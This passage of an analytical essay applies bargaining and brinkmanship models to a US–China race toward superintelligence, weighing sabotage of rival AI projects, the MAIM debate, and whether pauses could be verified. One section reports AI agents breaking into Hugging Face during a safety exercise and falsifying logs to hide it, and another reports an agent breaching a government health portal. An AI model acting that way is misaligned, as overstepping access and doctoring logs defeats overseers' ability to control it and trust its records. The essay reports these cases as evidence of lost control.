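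In the formula, doubt lowers A's resolve. If A is only 30 percent sure that B's project is the dangerous kind, its expected loss from letting the project run falls from 10 to 3, and its resolve falls from 30 to 12.5 percent. But A may not be able to wait for better evidence. If sabotage carries a 10 percent risk of war and this is A's last chance to act, A should sabotage the project once it is 20 percent sure that the project is dangerous. At that level of confidence, four out of five attacks would hit a project without the danger A feared.

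Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to get rivals to accept inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because A needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure them. A could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the dangerous project, but that would make war more likely.

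MIRI also objects that MAIM lacks a clear red line. AI systems take over research work gradually, so B can move ahead in steps that each seem too small to fight over. Suppose B divides its project into ten steps, each with a tenth of the stakes and danger. A's resolve over one step would be (0.1 + 1.1)/(0.1 + 39), or about 3 percent, compared with 30 percent over the whole project. A could let every step pass even though it would have fought over the whole project. A can avoid this only by treating the first concession as if it gave everything away, and B has to believe that A sees it that way.

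Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without a precise line. American generals have warned of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. They also think fully automated AI research could serve as a line, and that it would take months or years to lead to superintelligence. MIRI thinks superintelligence could follow too fast and proposes much earlier limits, on advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Such limits would be easier to monitor, but A would have to be willing to risk war over a danger that was still distant.

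### Sabotage that only delays

A damaged AI project can recover, because developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy and rebuild a data center. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI piece, had seen tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed both down.

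Let k be the chance that sabotage stops B's project for good. If it fails, A is no better off than if it had let the project run. The largest risk of war that A would accept is then

k(w + s)/(k(w + s) + d − s),

with A's own values for w, s and d. B will give up its project if the risk of war is greater than

(1 − k)(w + s)/((1 − k)(w + s) + d − s),

with B's values. A can make a useful threat only if its own limit is higher than B's.

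| Chance that sabotage works (k) | A's limit if it fears AI | A's limit if it doesn't | Risk needed to make B stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 5% | Any |
| 50% | 17.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 9.7% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

If A does not fear AI, it will carry out its threat only if sabotage has a better than even chance of working. If it does fear AI, a chance of about 1 in 9 is enough. Sabotage that is less likely to work therefore lowers A's resolve, but it also makes A's fear more important, because only a fearful state would still carry out the threat.

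The last column supports another of MIRI's arguments. The less likely sabotage is to work, the more A has to rely on the danger of war to make B stop, so it may have to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

B can also try to deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Suppose B's threats raise the risk that sabotage leads to war to 20 percent. A would still act if the sabotage were certain to work, but not if it had only a 50 percent chance of working. Better defenses and threats of retaliation therefore reinforce each other.

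Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. The threat could make B spend money on protection, or push it toward safer methods than fully automated research. If this cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 4 percent, A would be much safer, but its resolve would fall to 15 percent. Partial success would therefore make A less willing to press for more.

Some researchers at RAND would rather make sabotage less attractive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which would lower k for an attacker. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. If A expected to stay secure even if B won the race, its s would be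 lower and it would have less reason to attack. This could ease a fear of domination, but it would do little to reassure a state that expects an escaped AI to kill everyone.

### A threat that the rival does not believe

B's own lack of fear can lead it to misjudge A. If B thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy, it may assume that A privately agrees and only wants to hold back a competitor. B would then put A's resolve, the highest risk of war A would accept, at 5 percent when it is really 30. If A threatened sabotage that carried a 10 percent risk of war, B would expect A to back off and would keep going, so A's resolve would give it no leverage. A would then carry out the sabotage, and both would face a risk of war that B could have avoided by taking A's fear seriously.

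Saying it is afraid won't help A by itself, just as saying it is unafraid doesn't help a state. A could prove its fear by taking a step with a war risk above 5 percent, the most it would accept without that fear, but this would be dangerous. Strictly limiting its own AI projects would be safer. The limits wouldn't be conclusive proof, but if A races ahead with its own projects, it will find it hard to convince anyone that its rival's project might end the world.

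The other possibility is that A itself has doubts. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a government would have to be very confident that AI is a grave threat before it attacked a data center, and that most people still see training an AI system as normal and a missile strike on one as outrageous. If A put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, its resolve would be only 7.5 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands prepare for such attacks even when the stakes are low, and that norms will change as the danger becomes clearer. They are probably right about the preparations, but preparing for an attack doesn't show that a head of government would risk a war.

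### Which disaster does escalation make more likely?

Whether lower fear of AI helps a state in a dispute depends on which disaster the next step would make more likely. Releasing a powerful system without safety tests raises the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the less fearful state is more willing to do it. A cyberattack on the power plant that supplies a data center raises the risk of war, and the state that is more afraid of its rival's AI project has more reason to launch one.

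Some steps increase the risk of both war and catastrophe. B might respond to sabotage by hiding its project and skipping tests to finish sooner. If sabotage has an even chance of working, but failure would raise the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 15 percent, the largest risk of war A would accept falls from 17.6 to about 11 percent. If failure would raise the chance of catastrophe above 22 percent, A shouldn't attempt sabotage even with no risk of war.

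When sabotage is unlikely to provoke B in this way, A has reason to shift a dispute from training runs to data centers and power plants. B would rather keep competing to build the most powerful system.

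## Whether the American and Chinese AI rivalry fits these models

Writers on AI races usually have the United States and China in mind, but asking which of them is A and which is B makes sense only if the models fit their rivalry. Powell developed his model of brinkmanship for states with nuclear weapons, and he warns that the lessons of deterrence theory change with the conditions. His model requires that each state see some outcome as worse than giving in, and that their actions raise a risk of that outcome that neither fully controls. In an AI race, each state must also have some way to see that its rival has backed down, because a state that stops training a new system keeps its chips and data centers.

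Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose findings on the Cuban missile crisis show what good evidence would look like. Leading officials believed nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side. They accepted some risk of it and deliberately used that risk to influence what the Soviet Union could do. For AI, the public evidence up to December 2026 is thinner and consists mostly of speeches, official accounts of summits and new rules on chips.

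### What each government has said

In September 2026 President Trump spoke of AI mainly as a contest to win. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his claim that America leads China and will keep leading. Before Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, Trump opposed new rules that might slow development but said the authorities could step in if necessary, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). In November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good". But he also said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported.

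A voluntary safety agreement between the White House and AI companies would not show how worried Trump is. A government with little fear of catastrophe could sign one while giving up almost nothing, and a frightened government might sign the same agreement because the companies would accept nothing stricter.

Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, has sounded more worried. In a speech on November 10, he said that Washington and Beijing should guard against shared risks, compare methods of testing models before release and keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that ten days later he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous"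 Chinese models, an argument that makes fear of AI a reason to race.

Xi has spoken more directly about control. On November 19 he told Trump that their countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This one-sentence summary in Chinese state media does not make clear whether Xi had in mind an AI system that escapes its developers, weapons that fire without orders, or something else.

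Not all Chinese experts conclude from Xi's remark that AI development should slow down. At a forum in Hong Kong, several rejected American executives' calls for a slowdown, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, put development above everything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University thinks AI systems have already begun to help improve themselves, but he also opposed a slowdown. These experts take the danger seriously but still want to keep going, a position close to Bessent's. They advise or study the government but do not speak for it.

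### Whether the statements reveal a difference in fear

Each president would have reason to talk as he does even if both feared catastrophe equally, so their words alone don't show that the United States is B, the less fearful state. The country in front loses most from a limit on speed, while the country behind can gain from one and can look responsible by asking for it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Governments also have a reason to sound less frightened than they are, since a reputation for low fear can win concessions.

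Trump's slogan is about the size of the prize and doesn't show how bad he thinks a catastrophe would be. A state that feared catastrophe as much as A would still act like B if it cared enough about winning. American chip policy is ambiguous in the same way. On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through computing power rented abroad, and Beijing objected. The rule suggests that Washington badly wants to stay ahead, but it would make just as much sense for a government that was terrified of AI and trusted only its own laboratories.

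The models also simplify by assigning each state a single value for how bad disaster would be. A president, a treasury and a commerce department may each value it differently, and an outsider would have to guess whose valuation would count in a crisis. Bessent had to play down his differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. One economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought that officials in Beijing blamed divisions inside the administration for the latest curbs.

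It is unclear whether both governments meet Powell's requirement that some outcome be worse than giving in. Neither president's remarks compare an AI catastrophe with defeat. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, lists shared concerns that include attacks on infrastructure, help with biological weapons and agents that slip out of control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a channel for reporting incidents to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government could think that terrible and still prefer it to losing the race. If it expects nothing much worse, it is playing a prisoner's dilemma rather than chicken.

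### Companies and the public

Warnings from inside the industry are more explicit. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. On November 30 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays urging more caution. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted Wang's essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In a poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

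Roussel and colleagues treat expert statements, government actions and polls as evidence that the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI is rising, which makes a joint pause more likely in their model. They may be right about researchers and the public, but in the model states make the choice, and a state's perception may not match either group's. Trump was campaigning against limits in the same months that executives were asking for them.

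Companies can mislead in the other direction too. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, which opposes a one-sided moratorium, pointed to plans by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to pursue superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion. But these are one company's plans, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China as a state does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

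### The dialogue that was due by November

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On September 25 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", but it uses that term for AI in general, so the wording isn't evidence that Washington worries about superintelligence in particular.

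It is unclear whether the exchange took place. On October 8 a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman gave no date and referred a reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but on November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th, but this does not establish that the meeting was held.

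Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen summit that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Even a firm agreement would not show that either leader fears AI catastrophe, because a leader with no such fear might still want to keep control over the decision to go to war. The talks show that both governments consider some AI risks worth discussing, but because both took part, they don't show which is more afraid.

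### A risk that neither side fully controls

Schelling explained how a state could use the danger of losing control, but Powell notes that he gave no systematic evidence that events in a nuclear crisis could get out of control. Later research on accidents and military command supplied much of that evidence. Events in 2026 have begun to provide similar evidence for AI. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

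These incidents are good evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents, but they fell far short of a disaster that ruins two countries. They also do not show that American projects are more dangerous than Chinese ones, because a country that does not require incident reports may hear of fewer incidents.

They also don't show how much a second racer adds to the risk, which can determine whether a state would rather pause or join the race. The control failure in one company's exercise doesn't help estimate that added risk.

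Expert surveys don't help much either, because their forecasts are about the arrival of advanced AI and don't separate a world with one racer from a world with two. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 percent risk on surveys in which the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 percent. Experts in an earlier survey put the combined chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. A figure of 15 percent is a reasonable judgment between the two.

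There is better support for a different uncontrolled risk, that one government mistakes an accident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The new channel is meant for such cases, but the White House has not explained how it will work or who will run it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council cautions that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

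Trachtenberg's last finding, that officials used the danger on purpose, has no clear parallel in these events. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly threatened to build less safe AI unless the other gives way, and neither has said what giving way would mean. Kennedy wanted the missiles out of Cuba, which the Soviets could do in one step, but no single Chinese act would secure the lead in AI that the United States wants to keep. For now the rivalry looks more like a race in which danger is a side effect than a contest in which each side uses danger to pressure the other.

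### Whether a pause would be visible

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise. A pause in training is even harder to observe. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but a company can stop releasing models and keep training them. A data center that serves customers may look much the same from outside as one that trains a new model. Without access to the company's records or computers, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company tells them.

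The existing agreements provide no such access. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance even with the understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also have not settled which operations count as major. Bessent's proposal to compare testing methods could make both countries' models safer, but it would not let either country check whether the other had stopped training.

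How much this matters depends on how afraid each state is. Take the case in which a second racer adds no danger, so that the risk of catastrophe is q whether one state races or both do. If its rival is secretly racing, a state that pauses gives up an even chance of winning, which costs it 1 − q on average. If its rival really has paused, a state that races anyway exposes itself to a danger that it could have avoided, which costs it qd − (1 − q). It should therefore pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival has paused is greater than

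(1 − q)/(qd).

| Risk of catastrophe (q) | Confidence A needs | Confidence B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 90% |
| 15% | 30% | 57% |
| 20% | 21% | 40% |

The less fearful state, B, needs stronger proof that its rival has paused. At a 15 percent risk, A would pause even if it thought B was probably cheating, but B would not pause if it thought the same of A. Fairly weak inspections could still be enough for B. If B began with even odds that A had paused, and an inspection with a 50 percent chance of exposing a secret project found nothing, B's confidence that A had paused would rise to 67 percent.

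Poor visibility also gives a frightened state less reason to back down, because it can't prove that it has stopped. Suppose the danger stays at 1 percent a month until B is satisfied that A has stopped, and that this takes six months. A then faces an extra risk of disaster of about 5.8 percent after it has conceded, which roughly doubles its expected loss from backing down, from 1 to 2.05.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them

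| Quantity in the models | Public evidence up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gain from winning and cost of backing down (w and s) | Speeches and chip rules suggest that both are large, but give no size |
| Perceived cost of catastrophe (d) | Polls and warnings from experts and executives; no figure for either government |
| Chance that developers lose control of an AI system | Real incidents, none of them catastrophic |
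| Chance of catastrophe | Expert forecasts that differ widely |
| Extra risk from a second racer | No measurement |
| What each government believes about the other's fear | No direct evidence |
| Chance of detecting a secret breach of a pause | No measurement, and no agreed inspections |

The evidence is strongest on whether control can fail, a possibility every model here assumes. It is weakest on how the two governments' fears differ and what each believes about the other, which determine who has leverage. Trump has spoken more lightly of the danger than Xi has, but it would be a mistake to assign either country the role of B based on its leader's public statements.
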